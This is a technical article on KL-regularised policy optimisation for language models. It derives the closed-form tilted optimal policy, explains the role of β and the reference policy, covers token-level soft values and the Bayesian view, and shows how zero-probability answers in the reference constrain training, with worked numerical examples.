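# KL-regularised policy optimisation in language models: closed-form solutions and the role of the reference policy

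## Language models as policies, rewards and distance from a reference

KL-regularised policy optimisation is the usual mathematical description of a late stage in training a language model. The developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text and adjusts it so that its answers score higher on some measure of quality, the reward. Optimising only for reward can ruin the text, so the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's answers become less like those of a fixed earlier model, the reference policy. It equals a positive number β, the KL coefficient, multiplied by a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

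This trade-off has exactly one best solution over all possible policies, and a short formula gives it in terms of the reference policy, the reward and β. Real networks only approximate this solution, and many variants of the method change the formula or have none. To see when this happens, we need exact definitions of the probability of an answer, the reward and the divergence.

### From next tokens to whole answers

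A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number z_i, a logit, for every token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and −3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, and dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.728, 0.268 and 0.005. The last token is unlikely but still possible, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive.

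To produce an answer, the model draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats, until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_n | x, y_1, …, y_{n−1})

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used this product to treat a language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete answer.

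The support of a policy is the set of answers with probability above zero. A softmax model gives every token a positive probability, so in theory it has full support: every sequence of tokens within the length limit is possible. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the probability of a sequence can still be extremely small. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Software avoids such small numbers by adding log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives −69.3 for the same sequence.

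The number of possible answers is just as extreme. Ziegler and colleagues had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens write 24-token continuations, of which there are roughly 10¹¹³. A formula that sums over all answers can be exact and still be impossible to evaluate term by term.

### Three steps, and where the reference comes from

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents, which differs from answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues into unrelated text, eventually reaching the rights of plant breeders.

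The best-known recipe for turning such a model into an assistant comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. It has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the outputs that people preferred.
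3. Reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimiser adjusted the policy to raise the score, minus the KL penalty.

Human raters 85% of the time preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which also had 175 billion parameters.

The reference policy in this recipe is the SFT model. Training also starts from this model, so the policy and reference are identical at first and the penalty is zero. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead penalised departures from the pretrained model. For tasks about writing style, their reference was the pretrained model fine-tuned on books, with its logits divided by 0.7 to concentrate probability on the likelier tokens. Lambert describes the instruction-tuned model as the most common reference and an earlier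 checkpoint from reinforcement learning as an alternative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on a model trained to reason, reports periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy during training.

### From comparisons to rewards

Why rank outputs when one could ask people for a score? Ziegler and colleagues tried scores in early experiments and found that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained absolute numbers. Comparisons are easier, but they need a model that connects them to a numerical reward. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer to another depend only on the gap between their rewards:

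P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If y_1 and y_2 have equal rewards, people should prefer y_1 with probability one half. If the reward of y_1 is one unit higher, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, and a gap of two units gives about 0.88. This is a softmax over the two rewards, used as logits. The reward gap is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers y_1.

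The reward model is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected one). The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one unit higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit lower. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt, so comparisons cannot fix the reward's zero point. Zhao states as a proposition that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by convention, shifting the reward so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. This shift does not harm policy optimisation, because adding a constant to every answer's reward for a given prompt changes every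 policy's expected reward on that prompt by the same amount.

The fitted reward is a fairly noisy estimate. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In a cross-validation test, reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose data was held out of training. The reward is an extrapolation for answers unlike any that people compared, and a policy under strong pressure to raise the reward may well produce such answers. This is one of the main reasons for the penalty.

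### Measuring the distance

For two distributions p and q over the same answers, the KL divergence is the average, under p, of the logarithm of their ratio:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The KL divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping p and q usually changes its value.

The asymmetry is visible in a toy case where a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives A the highest probability, and a candidate policy π has moved some probability from A to C.

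| Answer | Reward | π_ref | π | log(π / π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.386 |

The reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of the last column weighted by the new policy's probabilities, which gives 0.2 × (−0.916) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.386 = 0.371. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), flips the signs and uses the reference's probabilities as weights, which gives 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1.386) = 0.320. Both values are in nats because the logarithms are natural. A single answer can contribute a negative amount, as A does to the reverse KL, but the total is never negative.

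According to Lambert, most implementations of learning from human feedback use the reverse KL as the penalty as of 2026. It is large when the policy puts probability where the reference has little, which is why C dominates the sum above. The forward KL is large when the policy puts little probability on outputs that are likely under the reference.

This difference is most extreme when a probability is zero. Suppose a policy assigns probability 0 to A, 0.6 to B and 0.4 to C. Its reverse KL is only 0.798, because an answer with zero weight adds nothing to the average. Its forward KL is infinite, because the sum now contains 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0). The roles switch if the zero is in the reference instead. If π_ref gave C zero probability, any policy that ever produced C would have an infinite reverse KL, however large the reward for C. The reverse KL can be finite only if the support of π lies inside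 the support of π_ref, which limits what training can reach.

A related quantity, entropy, measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) · log p(y)

A policy that always gives the same answer has entropy 0, and an even split over three answers has the maximum, log 3 or 1.099. In the toy case π_ref has entropy 0.943 and π has 1.055. Entropy is already part of the reverse KL, as one sees by splitting the logarithm of the ratio:

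KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y)

For π the two parts are −1.055 and 1.426, which again add up to 0.371. Penalising the reverse KL therefore favours policies that keep their answers varied and avoid answers that are improbable under the reference.

### The objective

The standard objective combines these pieces. For prompts x drawn from a training set, the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

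J(π) = E_x [ E_{y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

where E denotes an average. The inner average is the expected reward of the policy's own answers, and β sets the price of each nat of divergence. Three policies from the toy case show how much hangs on that price:

| Policy | Expected reward | Reverse KL | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at π_ref | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
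| Candidate π | 1.2 | 0.371 | 1.163 | 0.829 | 0.457 |
| Always answer C | 2.0 | 2.303 | 1.770 | −0.303 | −2.605 |

At β = 0.1, always giving the top answer is the best of the three policies. At β = 1, the candidate π is best. At β = 2, the penalty for even π's moderate shift from the reference exceeds the gain in reward. Some other policy may be better than all three, and the derivation of the formula addresses which policy is best overall.

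Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is valid. It also helped define their style tasks, since raters judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. With an artificial reward for positive sentiment, they found that letting the policy move further from the reference increased the reward but made the text less natural.

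They also found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. The values would have matched if each run had found the single best policy, so this is early evidence that the policy an optimiser finds can differ from the one that maximises the objective. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, until the policy settled near the target.

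The log ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could subtract the penalty at each token instead of once at the end of the answer. They also tried adding a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to reverse drops in performance on public language benchmarks, but the standard objective omits it.

The objective does not specify how to search for a good policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm in both OpenAI papers, samples answers from the current policy and compares their rewards with the predictions of a second network, the value model. It also limits how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value model because it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares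 each answer's reward with the group average. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04, with the KL penalty in the training loss instead of the reward.

The reward can also come from an automatic check instead of human comparisons. Such a reward is called verifiable, and is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the GRPO set-up of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, a verifier marks every sampled answer.

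## The standard objective: deriving its single best policy

Even three possible answers allow infinitely many distributions, so comparing candidates one by one cannot identify the best policy.

Ziegler and colleagues wrote the penalty into the reward itself. For an answer y to a prompt x, their policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

and the average of R over the policy's own answers is the objective J(π). This modified reward depends on the policy: the more often the policy gives an answer, the less that answer is worth. With a fixed reward, a policy could do no better than repeat the top answer forever. Here, repeating it lowers its value until other answers are equally worthwhile.

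The idea comes from control theory. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) described a controller that rescales the transition probabilities of a random process and is penalised by the KL divergence from the original process. With this penalty, a short formula gives the best control once the value of each next state is known. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) applied the divergence to whole trajectories, generalising Kappen's 2005 work on continuous systems. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this "KL-control" to sequence generators in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze a copy as the reference, and fine-tuned the network with rewards for following rules of music theory. Ziegler and colleagues took their KL term from this line of work.

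### The objective as a single divergence

An unrestricted policy can choose a separate distribution for every prompt, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt and drop x from the notation. The proof starts from two definitions:

Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The tilted distribution π*, also called a Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing by Z, the partition function, makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms of the second definition and solving for the reward gives

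r(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

The next step is to put this expression for r(y) into the objective:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

= Σ_y π(y) · [ β · log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β · log Z − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

The two terms in log π_ref(y) cancel. The probabilities π(y) add up to one, so β · log Z comes out of the sum unchanged, and what remains is a KL divergence from π to π*:

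J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, so the policy affects J only through the second term, which is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. The unique best policy is therefore π*, and its score is β · log Z. Any other policy scores lower by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The derivation relies on the fact that a KL divergence is zero only between equal distributions. This follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging under π shows that −KL(π ‖ π*) is at most the total probability that π* gives to the answers π can produce, minus one. This bound is never positive, so −KL(π ‖ π*) can be zero only if t = 1 for every answer π can produce, which means the two distributions are equal.

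### A second route through concavity

Todorov solved the control problem with a Lagrange multiplier, and the same method works here. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities π(y), and the KL divergence is strictly convex in them because t · log t is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave. At most one policy can therefore maximise J, because if two different policies did, the policy halfway between them would score higher than either.

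To find it, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) times a constant that is the same for every answer. The probabilities must sum to 1, so that constant is 1/Z. Any answer with nonzero probability under the reference policy also has nonzero probability under the optimal policy, because the slope of the penalty becomes infinite as an answer's probability approaches zero.

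This derivation also shows that, at the optimum, the modified reward r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β · log Z for every answer. Moving probability from one answer to another therefore cannot improve the objective.

### Conditions

Both arguments require β to be positive. At β = 0 there is no penalty, and any distribution over the highest-reward answers is optimal, so the optimal policy is not unique if two or more answers tie for the highest reward. A negative β would turn the penalty into a bonus for diverging from the reference.

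Z must also be finite. A length limit leaves finitely many answers, so finite rewards guarantee a finite sum, but the sum can diverge if length is unlimited and rewards are unbounded. Finally, the derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some distributions. The identity for J still holds for such a network, so training is still a search for a representable policy with the smallest reverse KL to π*. There may be several such policies, and usually no formula gives them.

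Uniqueness is also limited to the prompts that can occur in training. Answers to other prompts do not enter J at all.

### Three answers at three values of β

The answers A, B and C again have rewards 0, 1 and 2, but the reference now gives the best one less probability than before, with 0.70 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.05 for C. At β = 1 the tilting factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.718 and exp(2) = 7.389. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.700, 0.680 and 0.369, which sum to Z = 1.749. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy, about (0.40, 0.39, 0.21).

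| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reverse KL | log Z | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit at infinity | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 | 5.10 | 1.27 |
| Limit at zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | infinite | 2 |

In the β = 1 row, the expected reward of 0.81 minus the KL of 0.25 is 0.56, which matches the optimal value, log Z. The modified rewards are also equal, as they should be. They are 0 − log(0.400/0.70) for A, 1 − log(0.389/0.25) for B, and 2 − log(0.211/0.05) for C, all of which come to 0.56.

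Jaques and colleagues compared KL-control with a simpler method that adds the log probability under the reference to the reward but omits the entropy term, −log π. The best policy is then deterministic, because an answer's value no longer falls as the policy gives it more often. In the example at β = 1, the simpler objective equals −0.357 for A, −0.386 for B and −0.996 for C. Its best policy always gives A, the worst answer, and so earns less reward than the untrained reference.

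Small errors in the reward reduce J very little. Suppose a reward model scores C at 2.2 instead of 2. Tilting by the wrong reward at β = 1 gives a policy that falls short of the best J by only 0.0036. An error of 0.4 gives a shortfall of 0.0153, a little over four times as much. The shortfall equals β · KL(π ‖ π*), which grows roughly with the square of the error when the error is small. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this property in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* to study a learner that repeatedly picks answers, observes noisy rewards and improves its estimates. They proved that its total shortfall from the optimum need grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, whereas an earlier bound grew with the square root.

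### What β does

Reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β. Rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with β = 10 give the same policy as rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with β = 1. A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on answers from the reference policy. They then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

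Comparing two answers removes Z altogether:

π*(y_1) / π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1) / π_ref(y_2)] · exp((r(y_1) − r(y_2)) / β)

With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. With β = 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. These tilts are very strong, so a policy that training has moved only part of the way towards the optimum π* may look far more moderate than π* itself.

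As β goes to infinity, all the factors approach 1 and the optimum approaches the reference. For large β, the expected reward exceeds that of the reference by approximately the variance of the reward under the reference, divided by β. In the example, that variance is 0.3275, so the approximation gives a gain of 0.082 at β = 4, compared with an actual gain of 0.090.

As β approaches zero, probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers that have nonzero probability under the reference. Tied answers share it in proportion to their reference probabilities. If B also had reward 2, the limit would give B 0.83 and C 0.17, whereas at β = 0 exactly, any split between them would be optimal. As β decreases, an answer's probability rises while its reward is above the policy's average and falls afterwards, so answers with intermediate rewards can rise before they fall. B peaks at 0.40 when β is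 about 0.76, where the average reward reaches B's reward of 1.

### β as the price of a KL budget

A developer could also set a limit K and maximise expected reward among policies whose KL from the reference is at most K. The tilted distributions solve this problem too. Take the optimum at some β and let K be its KL. Any other policy within the limit has a J no higher than the optimum's and a penalty no larger, so its expected reward cannot be higher. In the example, no policy within 0.25 nats of the reference has an expected reward above 0.81. Always answering C has a KL of log 20, or 3.00 nats, and raising K beyond that does not increase the highest achievable expected reward.

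At the optimum, β is the marginal gain in expected reward per nat of KL divergence from the reference. Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the optimum's expected reward by 0.065 and its KL by 0.068, or about 0.95 reward per nat. For smaller steps, this ratio approaches β. Prompts that share one β have the same marginal rate but can have different KLs. The optimal policy will generally be further from the reference on prompts where the reward varies more among the reference's answers.

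Ziegler and colleagues' adjustable β puts this view into practice. Their targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment, and the update rule was

e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the measured KL is 15, the relative error of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so β rises by 2%. Even at this maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double, so one noisy measurement has little effect. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert traces the idea to the original PPO paper, where one variant doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. According to Lambert, practitioners later returned to a small fixed β or dropped the KL term.

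### The same optimum, one token at a time

A language model chooses tokens, while the formula describes whole answers. To translate between them, let s stand for the prompt and the tokens written so far, and let sa be the same text with token a added. The soft value of s is

V(s) = β · log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

where the average runs over the complete answers y that the reference would write starting from s. A finished answer has V = r(y), and before the first token V = β · log Z. The reference first draws a token and then continues from there, so the values satisfy a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the answer:

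V(s) = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(V(sa)/β)

The optimal policy gives token a a probability equal to its share of the tilted weight of all completions from s:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((V(sa) − V(s)) / β)

Multiplying these probabilities along an answer cancels the intermediate values, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain, which gives exp(r(y)/β)/Z times the reference probability, the formula for whole answers. *Sequence Tutor* has the recursion in slightly different notation, and *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) gives the token formula with the value of each next token written as a Q function.

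In the example, suppose answer A begins with the token u, and B and C both begin with v. The reference policy assigns v probability 0.30 and, given v, assigns C probability 1/6. At β = 1, the soft value is 0 after u and 1.252 after v. At the start it is 0.559, as before. The optimal policy therefore assigns v probability 0.30 · exp(1.252 − 0.559) = 0.60 and, given v, assigns C probability 0.352, so the overall probability of C is 0.21.

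The soft value after v lies between the reference's average reward, 1.167, and the best available reward, 2. It approaches the average as β grows and the best as β shrinks. Choosing the first token correctly requires knowing the rewards that later tokens can earn, because the first token earns nothing by itself. A method that reweighted each token only by its immediate reward would leave v's probability at 0.30, and C would end up with about 0.11.

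The cancellation requires each step to be deterministic, meaning that adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) states this assumption in its token-level set-up. If a tool or a user could insert unpredictable text midway, the policy could not tilt the probabilities of that text, and the product would no longer match the formula for the complete exchange.

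### Why nobody can compute Z for a real model

Z is a sum over all possible answers, which are far too many to list. The recursion avoids listing whole answers, but it needs a value for every possible beginning of an answer. There are nearly as many of these, because a language model's next-token probabilities depend on the entire text so far. Exact methods can need a lot of memory even on much smaller problems. Kappen and colleagues' method required about 15 gigabytes for a block-stacking task with four blocks, six positions and eleven steps.

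Z can instead be estimated by sampling from the reference, since it is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. This works badly when the reference rarely produces the answers that contribute most to Z. In the example at β = 0.25, C contributes 91% of Z but appears in only 5% of samples. Ten samples miss C about 60% of the time, and the estimate of Z then averages about 15, compared with a true value of 163.

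Ziegler and colleagues estimated how much reward the optimal policy would earn at small KL values, using an artificial sentiment reward. They drew many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, the number in their main experiments, the trained policies earned well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap. Larger KL values required too many samples for this method. At 10 nats, a typical answer from the policy is about 22,000 times likelier than under the reference, so the reference alone would take roughly that many attempts to produce it.

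Training does not need Z. Because β · log Z is the same for every policy, it does not affect the direction in which J increases, and the optimiser can estimate that direction from the current policy's answers. Reinforcement learning therefore approaches the optimal policy without evaluating the formula that defines it.

Another option is to leave the model's weights alone and sample from π* approximately. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that developers can reach only through an API. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, using the unmodified model as the reference, and at certain steps it drops attempts with low estimated value and duplicates promising ones. With exact soft values and enough attempts, the results would follow π*. The researchers estimated the values with a small separate network trained on ordinary future reward,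 which is easier to learn from single attempts but introduces some bias. On simulated online shopping, science experiments and crafting tasks, the method outperformed prompting, and with enough computation at inference it also outperformed GRPO-trained models.

### The reference as a prior

The tilted distribution has the same form as Bayes' rule, in which a prior times a likelihood, divided by a normalising constant, gives a posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference as the prior over answers, exp(r/β) as the likelihood supplied by the reward, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

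Their derivation sets β = 1 and assumes that rewards are never positive, so that exp(r(y)) can be the probability that answer y counts as "optimal", a yes-or-no event. Any reward with an upper bound can be shifted to meet this assumption without changing the optimum. Subtracting 2 from the example's rewards makes the probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. An answer drawn from the reference is then optimal with probability 0.70 · 0.135 + 0.25 · 0.368 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.237, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior (0.40, 0.39, 0.21), the same distribution as before.

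We can therefore sample from π* by drawing an answer from the reference, keeping it with probability exp(r(y)), and otherwise trying again. In the example, this keeps about one draw in four. At β = 0.25, the equivalent procedure keeps about one in eighteen.

In this set-up Z is the probability that an answer from the reference is optimal, and the identity for J becomes

log Z = J(π) + KL(π ‖ π*)

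In this role, J is what statisticians call the evidence lower bound. Variational inference approximates a posterior by maximising this bound, so training with a KL penalty is a form of variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues think this view separates two questions that reinforcement learning treats as one: which distribution the developer wants, and how to approximate it. For example, a developer who wants no swear words can define the target as the reference distribution restricted to texts without them, and then choose between fine-tuning and filtering. Likewise, a failure can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation of a good one. In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) adds that learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a target distribution, a strictly broader class of methods.

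Korbak and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without the KL penalty makes the best policy collapse onto the top answers, even if the reward is perfect, while methods that match a target distribution without maximising a reward work well. They conclude that the divergence explains why combining it with reward maximisation succeeds. But the identity doesn't favour either description, since both have the same optimum. The empirical part of their argument is also weaker now. Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL term, so reward maximisation without it does not always lead to the degeneration they describe.

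They acknowledge several limits. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy can exploit its errors. A network may be unable to represent the posterior. Their account also doesn't explain why expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, as Bai and colleagues reported from Anthropic's experiments in 2022.

When β is large, the optimum stays close to the reference. Its gain in reward is then approximately the reward's variance divided by β, and its KL is approximately that variance divided by 2β², so the gain is approximately proportional to the square root of the KL. In the example, this square-root relation predicts a gain of 0.087 at β = 4, where the true value is 0.090, but only 1.29 at β = 0.25, where the true value is 1.56. Policies partway through training need not be tilted distributions, so the approximation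 is at best a partial explanation of such a relation during training.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view helps little in choosing settings such as β. In Bayesian terms, β determines how strongly the evidence is weighted relative to the prior. The derivation does not link the log odds behind a fitted reward model to the probability that an answer is "optimal", so developers still have to find β by experiment.

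## Zero and near-zero probabilities in the reference policy

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), so any answer with probability zero under the reference also has probability zero under the optimal policy, for any positive β and any finite reward. Similarly, in Bayesian inference, no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. A reference with full support avoids this, but the optimum exists and is unique even without full support.

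### What full support secures

If there are finitely many answers and the reference gives each a positive probability, the reverse KL is finite for every policy. Its largest possible value is log(1/p), where p is the smallest reference probability. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C, the maximum is log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 nats, reached by the policy that always answers C.

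The optimal policy also gives every answer a positive probability, so we can recover the rewards from it, up to a constant. The reward of y equals β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant shared by all answers. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this log ratio as an answer's score. If an answer has probability zero under both policies, the ratio is undefined, and any finite reward would be consistent with those policies.

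Proofs that need a continuous objective also depend on finite penalties. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) study a game in which one model inserts errors into mathematical reasoning and another learns to detect them, each with a KL penalty towards an initial model. Their proof that an equilibrium exists relies on payoffs being continuous in the policies. If an initial model assigned zero probability to some output, any policy that gave that output positive probability would have a payoff of minus infinity, and this step of the proof would fail. Restricting each player to its initial model's support would fix the problem.

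### Deleting an answer from the example

The optimal policy exists and is unique even without this assumption. If the reference policy gives some answers zero probability, any policy that gives those answers positive probability has an objective value of minus infinity, which is worse than the reference policy's own value. For all other policies, the derivation still holds with its sums taken over the reference's support. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove this result for rewards of 0 and 1 in *The Invisible Leash?*, allowing only policies that assign zero probability wherever the reference does.

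If C is removed from the reference in the three-answer example, rescaling the other two probabilities gives 0.737 for A and 0.263 for B. At β = 1 the tilted weights are 0.737 and 0.715, so Z = 1.452 and the optimal policy is (0.507, 0.493, 0). The maximum of J is 0.37, compared with 0.56 when C had a reference probability of 0.05. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches always answering B, with an expected reward of 1 instead of the 2 it would approach if C were still available. Raising C's reward from 2 to two million would not change the optimal policy or the maximum of J. If the objective penalises the reverse KL from several references, an answer is excluded when any one of them gives it zero probability.

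### One in a million

Now give C a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and leave A and B almost unchanged. The reference has full support again, so the optimal policy gives C a positive probability at every β. How small must β be before C matters? C overtakes another answer y when

β = (r(C) − r(y)) / log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(C))

For A this is 2 / log(737,000) = 2 / 13.51, or about 0.15. For B it is 1 / log(263,000) = 1 / 12.48, or about 0.08. When C overtakes A, it still matters little, because A and C each have only about 0.3% of the probability and B has the rest. As the value falls below 0.08, C quickly gains nearly all of the probability.

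| β | C's optimal probability if π_ref(C) = 0.05 | if π_ref(C) = 10⁻⁶ | if π_ref(C) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.000005 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 0.05 | over 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0 |

The β thresholds fall slowly as an answer becomes rarer, because they depend on the logarithm of the reference probabilities. If C had a probability of 10⁻¹² instead of one in a million, it would overtake B at a β of about 0.038. With C at one in a million and the rewards in this example, the optimal policy would answer C more than 99.999% of the time at a β of 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*.

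Training is unlikely to reach the formula's solution, because the optimiser learns C's reward only by sampling C. A group of 64 answers from the reference contains C about once in 16,000 groups, and 690,000 samples give only a 50% chance of drawing it. Until C is sampled, its reward has no direct effect on the updates. A fixed dataset of answers drawn from the reference will probably lack C too. The formula and the trained policy can therefore give an answer like C very different probabilities, even though every condition for the formula holds.

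### Softmax models, masks and truncated sampling

An ordinary language model resembles the one-in-a-million case. Its softmax gives every completion a nonzero probability, but Wu and colleagues note that many correct completions are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them.

Exact zeros come from restrictions on sampling. A token mask sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, for instance to force the output into a valid file format. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If A, B and C were single tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, top-p sampling at 0.95 would keep A and B and drop C, as in the example with the deleted answer.

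Long answers are more exposed to this than short ones, because dropping one necessary token anywhere rules out the whole answer. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 creates no zeros by itself, but it makes rare tokens rarer and so more likely to fall outside the top-p set. At a temperature of 0.6, a token with probability 0.01 has a weight of about 0.0005 before rescaling.

A truncated distribution also causes problems as a reference. An unmasked softmax policy gives every token some probability, so its reverse KL from a reference with any zero is infinite, whatever the policy's weights are. Either the policy must be restricted to the same tokens or the reference must be left untruncated. Truncating only when testing a model avoids this problem, but if the model then fails to find an answer, the truncation may be the cause.

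### A reference that is too certain

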